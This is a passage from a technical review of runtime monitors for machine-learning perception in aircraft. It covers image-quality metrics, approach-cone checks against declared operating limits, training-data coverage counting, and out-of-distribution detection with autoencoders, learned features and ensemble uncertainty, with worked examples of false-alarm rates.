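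This is good evidence that an edge metric can detect heavy blur, but the test was easy. All the images came from one airfield, and three layers of tape is a severe fault. Lighter blur might produce values that overlap with those of sharp images. Torens and colleagues compared the taped flight's images with those from other test flights, but did not count how many the training-based limits would have rejected. They also give no separate precision or recall for the taped flight, so it is unclear how much the blur harmed detection.

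### Blinded regions in a normal image

A metric computed over the whole image can stay normal while part of the image is useless. Suppose the sun turns one of the traffic detector's 54 tiles completely white, hiding any aircraft inside it. If the image's average brightness was 0.45 before, it rises only to 0.46, ignoring the overlap between tiles. That is well within the limits of 0.25 and 0.75 from the earlier example.

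Metrics averaged over the whole image hardly change when the target aircraft fades into the haze or even disappears. An aircraft that covers 10 x 10 pixels takes up less than a thousandth of 1% of a 12-megapixel image.

Cima and colleagues therefore consider local metrics, computed separately on parts of the image, particularly relevant to traffic detection, because nobody knows in advance where an aircraft will appear. A local metric would expose the white tile at once. But the monitor now makes 54 checks per image instead of one. If each check rejects 1% of normal tiles and the tiles are independent, the share of normal images with at least one rejected tile is

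$$1-0.99^{54}\approx 42\%$$

Neighbouring tiles usually share the same light and haze, so they are correlated and the true figure will differ. It could be from 1%, if the same images cause every rejection, to 54%, if no two tiles fail together. If tiles were independent, bringing the total down to 1% would require each check to reject only about one normal tile in 5,400. Estimating limits that extreme takes many training images, and the wider limits would let more degraded tiles through.

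Tiles also vary more than whole images do. A tile of clear sky has almost no edges and very low entropy, but the same values would be a warning sign in a tile that should show a town. A single set of limits for all tiles would have to be wide enough to accept clear sky, so it would also accept a town hidden by fog. Separate limits for sky and ground would be stricter, but the monitor would have to locate the horizon, which moves through the image whenever the aircraft pitches or rolls.

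### Metrics after normalisation

The traffic detection system rescales each colour channel before the image reaches the detector. For an image with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new value of each pixel is

$$x'=\mu_0+\sigma_0\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the fixed targets. Afterwards, every image has the same mean and the same spread in each channel, whether it was taken at noon or at dusk. A monitor that measures mean grey level or contrast at this stage will find nothing unusual in a dark image. It has to measure the image before the rescaling.

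Rescaling amplifies noise as much as detail, so it cannot recover a lost runway, but other metrics may reveal the change. If a dark image uses only 20 grey levels, stretching them over the full range still leaves 20, so the entropy can be no higher than 4.3 bits. The edge metric may rise sharply because the amplified noise exceeds the threshold of 25 in many places. An image that had too few edges could end up with a normal number after brightening.

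Cameras cause a similar problem when they adjust their own settings. As the light fades, automatic exposure and amplification keep the brightness steady while motion blur or noise increases. A monitor could also read the exposure time and amplification, which would show that the camera was compensating for low light.

More elaborate corrections can make detection worse. Histogram equalisation, for example, spreads an image's grey levels more evenly over the available range. *A Dual-Branch Collaborative Framework for Joint Optimization of Underwater Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that it lowered a detector's mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.794 to 0.769 on one set of underwater images. The drop is small and underwater images differ from aerial ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a clearer-looking picture is easier for a detector.

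### When metrics and detector performance disagree

An image-quality metric can be normal while the target is invisible, as with a white aircraft in front of a white cloud in an otherwise sharp and colourful scene. In *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with small birds in large images from fixed ground cameras. They grouped 529 birds by contrast and compared the recall of five models on each group.

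Contrast measured inside the box around each bird was clearly a better guide to recall than contrast measured over the whole image. All five models had their lowest recall in the group with low contrast inside the box, between 6 and 38 percentage points below the best group. When contrast was measured over the whole image, the worst group was low contrast for two models, medium for another two and high for the fifth. The images came from only four recording sessions, so differences between sessions may have affected the groups.

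In flight, a monitor can use this measurement to flag a faint detection as doubtful, but not to find an aircraft that the detector missed. Arriaga Santana and colleagues took the boxes from human markings, whereas the monitor has a box only where the detector has already found something.

Metrics can also be abnormal while the detector works. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three ship detectors on simulated images with varying blur, noise and resolution. Small to moderate degradation caused no sudden breakdown in any of them, so a monitor with tight limits would have rejected many usable images. The detectors failed most consistently when images had both severe blur and severe noise. An edge count may look normal for such images, because blur removes edges and noise adds false ones. The paper includes no statistical analysis of how much the results vary, so the smaller differences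 it reports between detectors are weak evidence.

Dario and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement between monitor and detector when they used the four DLR metrics on runway images. The monitor accepted most of the images with light or moderate frosted blur on which the detector failed, and rejected most of the moderately or heavily foggy images that the detector handled correctly.

Some better metrics cannot work in flight because they compare each image with an undamaged original, which an aircraft does not have for the scene in front of it. In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) altered 2,126 driving scenes by compression and computer simulation and compared ten metrics with the performance of a detector and a second network that labels every pixel. The best predictor of performance was learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which uses a neural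 network to compare an altered image with its original. Entropy needs no original, but it varied more than any other metric and could not distinguish the types of alteration.

Developers can make the limits more meaningful by tying them to detector performance. They can degrade test images in small steps, record the metrics and the detector's errors at each step, and set the limit where the error rate becomes unacceptable. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out that similar-looking changes can affect detectors differently, so developers would have to repeat this process for every new detector. The limits would still cover only the kinds of degradation the developers tested.

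## Checking flight conditions and training coverage against declared limits

A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) compares flight conditions with the declared limits, so it can reject a sharp image if, for example, the aircraft is banked too steeply. Developers can use the same limits before the first flight to check whether their training images cover the declared conditions.

### Turning declared conditions into rules

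For runway detection, Dario and colleagues write the ODD as four rules:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centre line and the row of stripes at its start.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- The aircraft is landing in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The approach cone limits six numbers, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude. The position is relative to the aiming point, which lies 300 m past the start of the runway. Let $d$ be the distance to this point along the runway's centre line, $y$ the sideways offset from that line and $h$ the height above the runway. The two path angles are then

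$$\text{vertical}=-\arctan\frac{h}{d},\qquad \text{lateral}=\arctan\frac{y}{d}$$

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defined this cone for the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) changed the limits for a larger version of the dataset.

| Parameter | Original cone | Revised cone |
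|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 m to 5.6 km) from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the start of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | -2.2° to -3.8° | -1.8° to -5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | -4° to 4° | -3° to 3° |
| Pitch | -8° to 0° | -15° to 5° |
| Roll, either way | Up to 10° | Up to 30° beyond 4.5 km, 15° down to 2.5 km, 10° nearer |
| Yaw from the runway's direction, either way | Up to 10° | Up to 24° beyond 2.5 km, 18.5° nearer |

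In flight, the monitor would calculate the six numbers from satellite positioning, inertial sensors and a stored runway position, and reject the image if any number is outside its range. Engineers can verify such rules as they would other conventional code.

The cone narrows towards the runway, so the check needs more accurate positions as the aircraft descends. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft 3 nautical miles out is 291 m high and can be about 78 m above or below the path before it leaves the original cone. At 0.08 nautical miles it is about 8 m high, and a measurement error of just over 2 m could reverse the monitor's decision. Dario and colleagues did not test the effect of such errors, because their monitor used the positions stored with synthetic images, and those positions contain no sensor error.

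Bougacha and colleagues found that runway corner positions in an open database were usually off by a few metres. Small offsets between image sources could also put the same aircraft position inside the cone in one source and outside it in another. The team added tolerance margins to the limits. A monitor in flight would probably need margins too, or it might alternate between accepting and rejecting images near a limit.

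The limits are partly a matter of judgement. An aircraft banked at 20 degrees, 5 km from the runway, meets the revised limits but not the original ones, although both sets serve the same task. The original near limit also seems to conflict with the rule that the whole runway must be visible. Taken literally, that limit allows an aircraft to be 148 m before the aiming point. At that distance, the aircraft is already 152 m past the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera cannot show the whole runway.

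Dario and colleagues checked only the cone. A runway database could also show whether a runway has the required markings, and geometry can show whether an aircraft is in two cones at once. With parallel runways 400 m apart, an aircraft midway between them is in both original cones until it is about 2.9 km from the aiming points. This is a serious restriction, since Bougacha and colleagues estimate that 80% of commercial air traffic is at airports with two or more runways. Visibility is the hardest condition to check, because the monitor would have to find the runway in the image, which is the detector's task.

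### From flight conditions to image properties

The detector receives pixels rather than distances and angles, so developers also have to work out how each declared condition affects the image. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose projecting the geometry of the approach into the image, listing the visual features that identify a runway, and setting requirements for the data.

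The projection uses a standard camera model, which maps a point at $(X,Y,Z)$ in the world to pixel coordinates $(u,v)$:

$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}=K\,[R\mid t]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $R$ and $t$ describe the camera's attitude and position, $K$ contains its focal length and image centre, and $s$ is a scale factor. For a width seen face-on, this means the width in pixels is the focal length in pixels times the real width, divided by the distance. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 m wide then spans over 140 pixels at 280 m but fewer than 7 at 6 km. Distance limits therefore limit the runway's size in the image, while attitude limits determine where it can appear and how far it can tilt.

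Domain experts supply the visual features. Cappi and colleagues class a runway's four-sided shape, clear boundary and main markings as primary features, so an object without them is not a runway. Secondary features, such as a control tower, support a detection but are not necessary. Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should have no effect. Cappi and colleagues treat a detector's reliance on a tertiary feature as a bias to remove, for example by changing the training data.

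How useful these lists are depends on distance. From several kilometres away, the markings are too small to see, and a stretch of highway has much the same shape and boundary as a runway. Cappi and colleagues therefore suggest another list of features that rule out a runway, such as cars or a central divider, though these may be just as hard to see from far away.

Weather is harder to express as measurable limits than geometry. Cappi and colleagues suggest using ranges of brightness and contrast, perhaps with different distributions for Toulouse and Montreal, but they offer this only as an example and derive no limits. Their own ODD avoids the problem by allowing only clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which generated their images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. A declared limit can therefore reflect the available data rather than the conditions in which pilots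 need the system.

### Checking whether the data fill the declared space

Developers can compare their data with the declared limits one parameter at a time. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the share of images at or below a value in the data, $F_n(x)$, and the share that the specification calls for, $F(x)$:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_n(x)-F(x)\right|$$

If the specification calls for distances spread evenly from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, about 32% of the images should be within 1 nautical mile. If 50% are, $D$ is at least 0.18.

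Cappi and colleagues compared distributions by eye instead. Their plots of LARD show aircraft positions throughout the cone, and similar runway positions and box sizes in the training and test images. The plots also show too few large boxes, which may bias the detector's training for the part of the approach near the runway. The similarity between training and test images is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tool generated nearly all of them and both sets could differ from real approaches in the same way.

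Tests on single parameters can also miss gaps in combinations. Ten images could include each of ten distance ranges and each of ten roll ranges once, yet fill only 10 of the 100 combinations. A stricter check divides the whole space into cells, also called hypercubes, and counts how many contain data. With $b$ bins on each of $n$ parameters there are $b^n$ cells, so ten bins on each of the six cone parameters give a million. Adding time of day with ten bins makes it ten million. A dataset of 12,212 images could fill at most 1.2% of a million cells. Randomly sampled images fill fewer cells, because they increasingly land in cells that already have one. Filling all million cells would take, on average, about 14 million random images spread evenly across the space.

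*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of cells. Developers group related parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, choose bin sizes, and check that every remaining cell contains at least one data point. The demonstration uses VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that takes numbers such as altitude and vertical speed as input rather than images.

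Its five variables gave 55,296,000 cells. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and leaving out the system's previous advice reduced this to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues then removed encounters in which the aircraft were too far apart in height to come into conflict. With $\tau$ seconds left until the closest approach, the largest height difference that still matters, in feet, is

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min(1500,\;100+53.3\,\tau)$$

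A separation of 100 ft counts as a near collision, and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 53.3 ft per second, so with 10 seconds left, only height differences up to 633 ft matter. Encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically were also removed.

| | Before these removals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

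The dataset had 1.97 million rows, or up to about 300 for each filled cell, but more than 96% of the cells were empty. The low coverage percentages are unsurprising because Stefani and colleagues had not collected the data for coverage. The list of empty cells is more useful, since developers can turn it into new test scenarios.

Some of the removals are better justified than others. The height limit follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend. But an aircraft descending away from another 50 seconds before their closest approach could still level off and climb back, so moving apart does not prove that an encounter is harmless. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed also leaves out encounters in which it climbs or descends.

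The revised approach cone would allow a similar reduction for runway images, because it permits steep rolls and large yaw angles only far from the runway. This restriction rules out nearly half the combinations of distance, roll and yaw, but with ten bins per parameter, more than half a million cells would remain.

Balduzzi and colleagues also use a coverage ratio, for the position parameters of their landing system, but they define completeness differently from Stefani and colleagues. They say the data should be a sufficiently large random sample from the distribution expected in operation. Such a sample contains few rare combinations of parameters, whereas the cell method gives every cell equal weight. A dataset spread evenly over the cells is better for finding gaps, but the performance guarantee limits the average error over the operational distribution, not over the cells. Developers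 may therefore need one test set for finding gaps and another for estimating the average error in operation.

A filled cell is only weak evidence of safety. A single data point is enough to fill it, and Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows the developers tested the region, not that the system behaves correctly there. For image data, a cell also doesn't specify what the scene looks like. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches with five image sources, including the flight simulator X-Plane. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on that source and poorly on the other four, although all five covered nearly the same positions and attitudes.

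### Training images outside the limits

Counting empty cells does not reveal images that lie outside the declared space. Dario and colleagues compared LARD's synthetic training images with the original approach cone. Of 12,212 images, only 7,868 (64%) were inside the cone, and they discarded the rest before training. Yet Ducoffe and colleagues had built the dataset around this cone, and Cappi and colleagues had used it to show how to match data to an ODD.

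Ducoffe and colleagues list 14,433 training images. This count includes images of five runways set aside for comparison with real footage, which may explain why it differs from the other total. Dario and colleagues do not say why so many images were outside the cone. One possible reason is that the image generator added Gaussian noise to the centre of each parameter's range. Such noise has no hard limits, and even a small chance of exceeding each parameter's limits adds up over six parameters. If each parameter stayed within its limits 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so only $0.93^6\approx 65\%$ of the time. The plot of aircraft positions does not show roll, pitch or yaw, so it could not have revealed excessive values of these.

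Images outside the limits can still be useful for training. Bougacha and colleagues put a runway in a separate "extended" category if the aircraft exceeded a limit but stayed within twice the permitted range. A detector trained only on runways inside the limits found about 57% of the 8,178 extended runways in the test set, and one trained on both kinds found 95%. Inside the limits, the second detector had a lower mean average precision than the first, 0.63 compared with 0.70, because the calculation counted its detections of extended runways as false. When the calculation stopped counting those detections as false, the two scored 0.70 and 0.69. Developers can train on images from just outside the limits, but they need to identify them and keep them out of the tests that support the performance guarantee.

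### Conditions the rules do not cover

Most detection errors in the runway experiment occurred within the declared limits. The cone check accepted about three quarters of the undamaged test images on which the detector made an error.

Some declared conditions also go unchecked because no sensor measures them. LARD has no weather labels, so Dario and colleagues could not check the rule on clear weather. They made 15 damaged versions of each test image, with fog, blur, noise or excessive brightness, but the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The cone check would therefore give the same result for the original and every damaged version. In service, a weather report from the airport could help, but visibility there may differ from visibility along the camera's line of sight.

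Other conditions are missing from the rules because nobody thought to list them. Cappi and colleagues mention tyre marks, which help people, and may help a detector, recognise a runway. A newly resurfaced runway has none, yet it can satisfy all four rules. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that explicit parameters may miss aspects of the operating space that are hard to describe. They suggest also learning a description of that space from many unlabelled images. This description would probably capture more than a list of parameters, but engineers would find it harder to interpret.

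## Detecting images unlike the training data

Declared limits and simple image statistics cover only the properties somebody chose to check. Another kind of monitor learns from the training images what a normal image looks like, and rejects images that differ.

### Comparing images in fewer dimensions

A colour tile of 512 x 512 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is one point in a space with 786,432 dimensions. Real images fill only a small, irregular part of this space. Cima and colleagues give the example of all the images a camera could take over Switzerland within the declared conditions. Nobody can write down the boundary of that set. Developers count filled cells for flight parameters, but this is impractical for images because dividing each value into just "dark" and "bright" would already give $2^{786432}$ cells.

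Distances between raw pixels are also a poor guide to what an image shows. Brightening every value in the tile by one grey level, which nobody would notice, moves it a distance of $\sqrt{786432}\approx 887$. Adding a 10 x 10 pixel aircraft that differs from the sky by 50 levels in each colour moves it slightly less, by $50\sqrt{300}\approx 866$.

The usual remedy is to project each image onto a much smaller set of numbers and compare those. Average brightness is a projection onto one number, while learned projections typically keep tens or hundreds. Write $\pi$ for the projection, $\mathcal{X}$ for the operating space and $D$ for a set of images. Then

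$$D\sim\mathcal{X}\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(D)\sim\pi(\mathcal{X})$$

If the images are independent draws from the operating space, their projections are independent draws from the projected operating space. So if the projections have the wrong distribution, the images do too. But images can have the wrong distribution even when their projections have the right one, because the projection may have discarded the property that makes the images unusual. For example, a stretch of motorway and a runway can have the same brightness and colours, so a match in those values does not show that the camera is looking at a runway.

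Even the valid direction gives only statistical evidence in flight, because the monitor sees a few images rather than a whole distribution. One in a hundred images from the training distribution lies in its outermost 1%, so a single extreme value does not prove that anything is wrong.

Cima and colleagues say that the value of a match depends on how much information the projection keeps. For some learned projections, developers can measure this by reconstructing test images from the few remaining numbers and checking how much is lost. But they may not know which combinations of those numbers are normal, or how common each is. Normal values are easier to identify for altitude, because the declared conditions state its range.

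### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns of pixel values that account for most of the variation among the training images. It then describes a new image $x$ by how much of each pattern it contains. If $\mu$ is the average training image and the columns of $W$ are the patterns, the rebuilt image and its score are

$$\hat x=\mu+WW^{\mathsf T}(x-\mu),\qquad s(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

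A high score means that the familiar patterns cannot reproduce the image, so the monitor rejects it.

PCA can only add patterns together, so if it reproduces two images perfectly, it also reproduces their average perfectly. The average of a snowy approach and a summer one is a double exposure that no camera would take, yet its score would be zero. With few patterns, PCA also rejects normal images because of ordinary movement. Moving a runway edge a few pixels to the left changes the values of many pixels, so PCA needs many patterns to cover runways at different positions and angles, and with that many it accepts strange images.

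### Autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces these fixed patterns with two neural networks. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. Developers train the two together on normal images to make the difference between input and output as small as possible. In flight, the score is usually the mean squared error over all $n$ pixel values:

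$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes such a monitor in the safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. The monitor's encoder and decoder have three layers each, and it treats an image as out-of-distribution if the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold. The developers enabled it only for objects at least 10 m away because its results for closer objects were highly unreliable. A landing monitor might have similar trouble near touchdown, when the runway takes up much of the image.

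Autoencoders can also rebuild unfamiliar images well. If the code is long enough, the networks may learn to copy edges and textures of any kind, including those of objects absent from the training images. A nearly uniform image from inside a cloud is easy to rebuild even if the training data had no such images, whereas an image of a familiar town with fine detail may have a large error. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) therefore finds reconstruction error alone insufficient and also measures how far the code is from the codes of normal images. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) recommends compressing the code as much as possible while keeping enough information to rebuild normal images.

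A variational autoencoder is trained so that the codes of normal images follow a known distribution, usually a standard normal distribution for each number in the code. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) uses this to calculate a confidence that an image is normal, in a prototype that taxis an aircraft automatically. For a code $z$ and a scaling constant $\kappa$, the confidence is

$$\text{conf}(z)=\Big(\prod_i e^{-z_i^2/2}\Big)^{1/\kappa}$$

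The prototype ran in real time with a moderate computing load and flagged some unusual images. But the formula gives full confidence to a code of all zeros, which is atypical. If a code has 32 numbers that follow the intended distribution, their squares add up to about 32 on average, and hardly any normal image has a sum near zero. An unfamiliar image with a code near zero would get a higher confidence score than almost every training image.

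Cima and colleagues discuss a taxiing system that used a variational autoencoder as one of three checks. The second check compared the aircraft's position with safety margins, and the third compared the network's centreline with one found by conventional software. The developers did not regard the autoencoder as a trusted component or rely on it to enforce safety.

### Distances between learned features

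A third approach uses a separate network that was trained for another purpose and is left unchanged. This network produces a list of numbers for each image, called features, that describe the image's content. The monitor compares a new image's features with those of the detector's training images. Because the monitor doesn't use the detector itself, it meets the requirement of Dario and colleagues that OOD monitoring use only the input.

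Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, take features from vision foundation models, large networks trained on very diverse images. They argue that autoencoders and ordinary networks trained on limited data usually lack features rich enough for complex scenes. Their simplest score is the cosine of the angle between the new image's features $f$ and the average training features $\bar f$:

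$$c(x)=\frac{f\cdot\bar f}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert}$$

Measuring the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average training features takes only one comparison per image, but the average may not resemble any real image. Suppose the features of all day images point in one direction and those of all night images point at right angles to it. If there are equal numbers of each, the average points halfway between them, and every training image scores 0.71. An unfamiliar image whose features point in that halfway direction scores 1.

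The Mahalanobis distance also works with learned features, but it still measures distance from a single centre, and it needs far more data than it does with four image metrics. For 512 features, the covariance matrix contains 131,328 different values. Developers would have to estimate these from a dataset such as the 6,410 images of 22 runways in the experiment by Dario and colleagues. Keser and colleagues also test mixtures of several normal distributions, which can represent day and night as separate groups.

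A nearest-neighbour monitor scores an image by its distance to the closest training image, or to the $k$-th closest to reduce the influence of a single odd one. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its results depend heavily on which images are in the training set. A normal but rare scene has no close neighbours, so the monitor rejects it. If the training set includes a video sequence taken through a dirty lens, its near-identical frames provide many close neighbours, and the monitor accepts similar images. Storing the training images' features takes about 410 megabytes of memory for 200,000 images with 512 features of four bytes each.

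Keser and colleagues report that a monitor that models the distribution of a foundation model's features detected driving scenes unlike the training data, including scenes with fog or unfamiliar objects on the road, better than existing methods. As they filtered out more of the low-scoring images, a network that labels every pixel performed better on the rest. These results may not carry over to flight, since aerial views differ from street scenes and a foundation model may be too large for an onboard computer. The monitor also needs some examples of images unlike the training data to set its threshold, so the threshold may not suit kinds of image that nobody collected.

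No choice of features guarantees that the monitor and the detector respond to the same changes in an image. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), monitors based on learned features can be expected to detect new kinds of content more often than those based on conventional image statistics. But the survey also notes that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. A monitor could miss a change in runway markings that causes detector errors, or reject an image because of a change in field colour that does not affect the detector.

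### The FAA landing system's detector

The landing guidance system that Daedalean studied with the FAA in 2021 had two layers of out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring for its second network, which extracts the runway's geometry from a small crop of the image. The first layer was conventional software that checked the aircraft's position and simple image metrics. The sample requirements for the network included ranges such as 30 to 140 for brightness and 25 to 95 for contrast.

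The second layer used the uncertainty estimated by the four copies of the network. For each crop, the copies together produce a 6 x 6 matrix with the variances and covariances of the six geometric values. Some of these values are angles and others are distances in pixels, so Balduzzi and colleagues divide each entry by the typical size of that entry in training:

$$\text{score}(x)=\left\lVert\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\gamma\mid x)_{ij}}{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\sigma_j}\right)_{i,j}\right\rVert$$

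Here $\bar\sigma_i^2$ is the average variance of value $i$ over the training images, and the double bars denote a measure of the matrix's overall size. If the six values were uncorrelated, the measure used in the test would equal the largest of the six ratios. A crop with nine times the usual variance in one value and normal variance in the others would then score 9. Balduzzi and colleagues call this OOD detection, but Dario and colleagues' scheme classes it as OMS monitoring.

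Balduzzi and colleagues compared the scores of false runway detections that had occurred in flight with those of valid runway crops from the validation data. The two groups' scores were clearly separate. The table shows the results for three thresholds, given as multiples of the score that 99% of training crops stayed below.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 |
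| 0.66 (chosen) | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 |

Recall rises with the threshold, so a "positive" in these figures must be a crop that the monitor accepts as a runway. At the chosen threshold, the monitor therefore accepted 96.4% of the valid runways, and 1.4% of the crops it accepted did not show a runway.

At a given precision, the share of false detections that the monitor caught depends on how many valid runways and false detections were in the test. With 1,000 of each, a precision of 0.986 would mean that the monitor missed about 14 false detections and caught 98.6%. With 10,000 valid runways and 1,000 false detections, the same precision would mean that it missed about 137 and caught only 86%.

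In the false negatives that Balduzzi and colleagues show, the monitor rejected valid runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close. It probably rejects such images because its score includes aleatory uncertainty, which is high for a distant runway even if the training data contained many like it. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using only the disagreement between the four copies instead. In the version they tested, a stricter threshold protects better against false detections but shortens the distance from which the system can offer guidance.

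The reported results cover only false runway detections, although Balduzzi and colleagues list approaches outside the declared conditions and images with visual faults as further cases to test. They also chose the threshold that maximized the product of precision and recall on the same images they used to report results, so performance on new images may be somewhat worse.

### Recent results on aerial images

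Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested several out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods on overhead images. They trained networks to classify land use on one public dataset and tested them on two others. They used only the classes the datasets shared, so the places, sensors and image style changed while the categories stayed the same. The accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new datasets.

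For single images from that dataset, the Mahalanobis distance was best at separating old images from new ones, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.773. In other words, it rated a randomly chosen new image as more unusual than a randomly chosen old one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five other methods had AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.732.

Despite an AUROC of 0.773, the method misclassified 85% of one group at a threshold that classified 95% of the other correctly. Papers differ on which group the 95% refers to, so the monitor would either reject 85% of normal images while catching 95% of unfamiliar ones, or reject 5% of normal images while missing 85% of unfamiliar ones. Neither would be acceptable on an aircraft. The features came from the classifier, so features from a separate network might do better or worse.

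The calculation took 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, excluding feature extraction. Checking 54 tiles one after another would take 0.2 seconds, longer than the roughly 0.17 seconds between images from a camera that takes six a second.

Almansour and Tonguz had more success with groups of 16, 32 or 64 images, which they compared with the training data using statistical tests. Larger groups generally made the change easier to detect. If unfamiliar terrain raises a feature's value by half a standard deviation, the change is well within normal variation for a single image. The average over 16 independent images varies only a quarter as much, so the same change amounts to two standard deviations of that average, and over 64 images it amounts to four.

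But images taken in flight are not independent. At six a second, 64 images cover about 11 seconds and probably all show the same runway. Their features will differ from those of a training set with many runways, even if the set includes that one, so a test designed for independent images could raise an alarm on every normal approach. Collecting the group also delays the alarm, and Almansour and Tonguz leave this delay out of their timings. Tests on groups are probably more useful for checking after a flight whether the aircraft has been operating in unfamiliar conditions.

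### Rare images and false alarms

Even a much better monitor raises mostly false alarms if OOD images are rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is OOD, and the monitor flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 images, 100 are OOD. The monitor flags 95 of them and lets 5 pass. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal images, so the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 8.7\%$$

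A camera taking six images a second would take these 100,000 images in about 4.6 hours of flight, and the monitor would raise a false alarm every 17 seconds on average. The next table shows how the result changes with the monitor's accuracy and the frequency of OOD images. The monitor flags 95% of OOD images in every row.

| Share of images that are OOD | Normal images wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct | OOD images that pass, per 100,000 |
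|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.7% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% | 500 |

The third row uses the less favourable interpretation of the result from Almansour and Tonguz. The last row resembles a typical laboratory test, in which OOD images are common. Most flags are correct in such a test, but that is weak evidence of how pilots would experience the same monitor in service.

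Cima and colleagues ask developers to quantify the probability that out-of-distribution (OOD) data go undetected. In the first example, this is 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000, but both factors are hard to measure. The 0.001 is the frequency of unfamiliar images in service, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The 0.05 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor misses. It comes from tests on the kinds that developers collected, and the monitor may miss a much larger share of other kinds.

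The average detection rate also doesn't show whether the missed images are scattered or clustered. The 100 OOD images might all come from a single 17-second flight over unfamiliar terrain. If the five misses are scattered through that flight, the monitor still raises an alarm within about a second. A monitor that catches every image in 19 such flights and none in the twentieth also has a 95% detection rate, but it gives no warning during the twentieth.

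### Unfamiliar targets that cover a few pixels

Like an average metric, a learned score for the whole image depends almost entirely on the sky and terrain, which is a weakness in traffic detection. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds a tile with a typical error of 10 grey levels, which gives a mean squared error of 100. The tile also contains an unfamiliar aircraft of 10 x 10 pixels, which the autoencoder replaces with plain sky, causing an error of 50 levels at each of those pixels. Because the aircraft covers only 0.04% of the tile, the mean squared error rises to about 101, and a slightly rougher patch of forest could easily change it by more.

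Learned features have a similar weakness. Many image networks take inputs of 224 x 224 pixels. Shrinking a 512-pixel tile to that size leaves the aircraft about 4 pixels wide, and shrinking the full 4,290-pixel-wide camera image leaves it about half a pixel wide. The resulting features contain little information about the aircraft. A monitor that uses them may therefore accept an unfamiliar aircraft over familiar fields, or reject a familiar one because it is flying over an unfamiliar desert.

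Scoring small patches separately makes the aircraft stand out. In the example, the squared error in its patch is 2,500 instead of the usual 100. But each 512-pixel tile contains about 2,600 patches of this size, so the 54 tiles of one camera image contain about 140,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 normal patch in 10,000 would flag about 14 in every image.

Local scores may also flag all aircraft, familiar or not, because few patches in the training images contain an aircraft and an autoencoder may reconstruct any aircraft badly. To flag only unfamiliar aircraft, the monitor would have to find small objects and recognise which types the detector was trained on, which is nearly the detector's own task. Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor becomes this complex, developers can probably build a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the monitored function instead.

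The landing system avoids part of this problem by checking a crop around each detection. The crop is three times the size of the detector's box, so the runway fills much of it and strongly influences the score. A traffic detector could check its own detections this way and reject a traffic cone that it had marked as a helicopter. If the detector missed an aircraft, there would be no box and so no crop to check.

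## Detecting signs that the detector itself is failing

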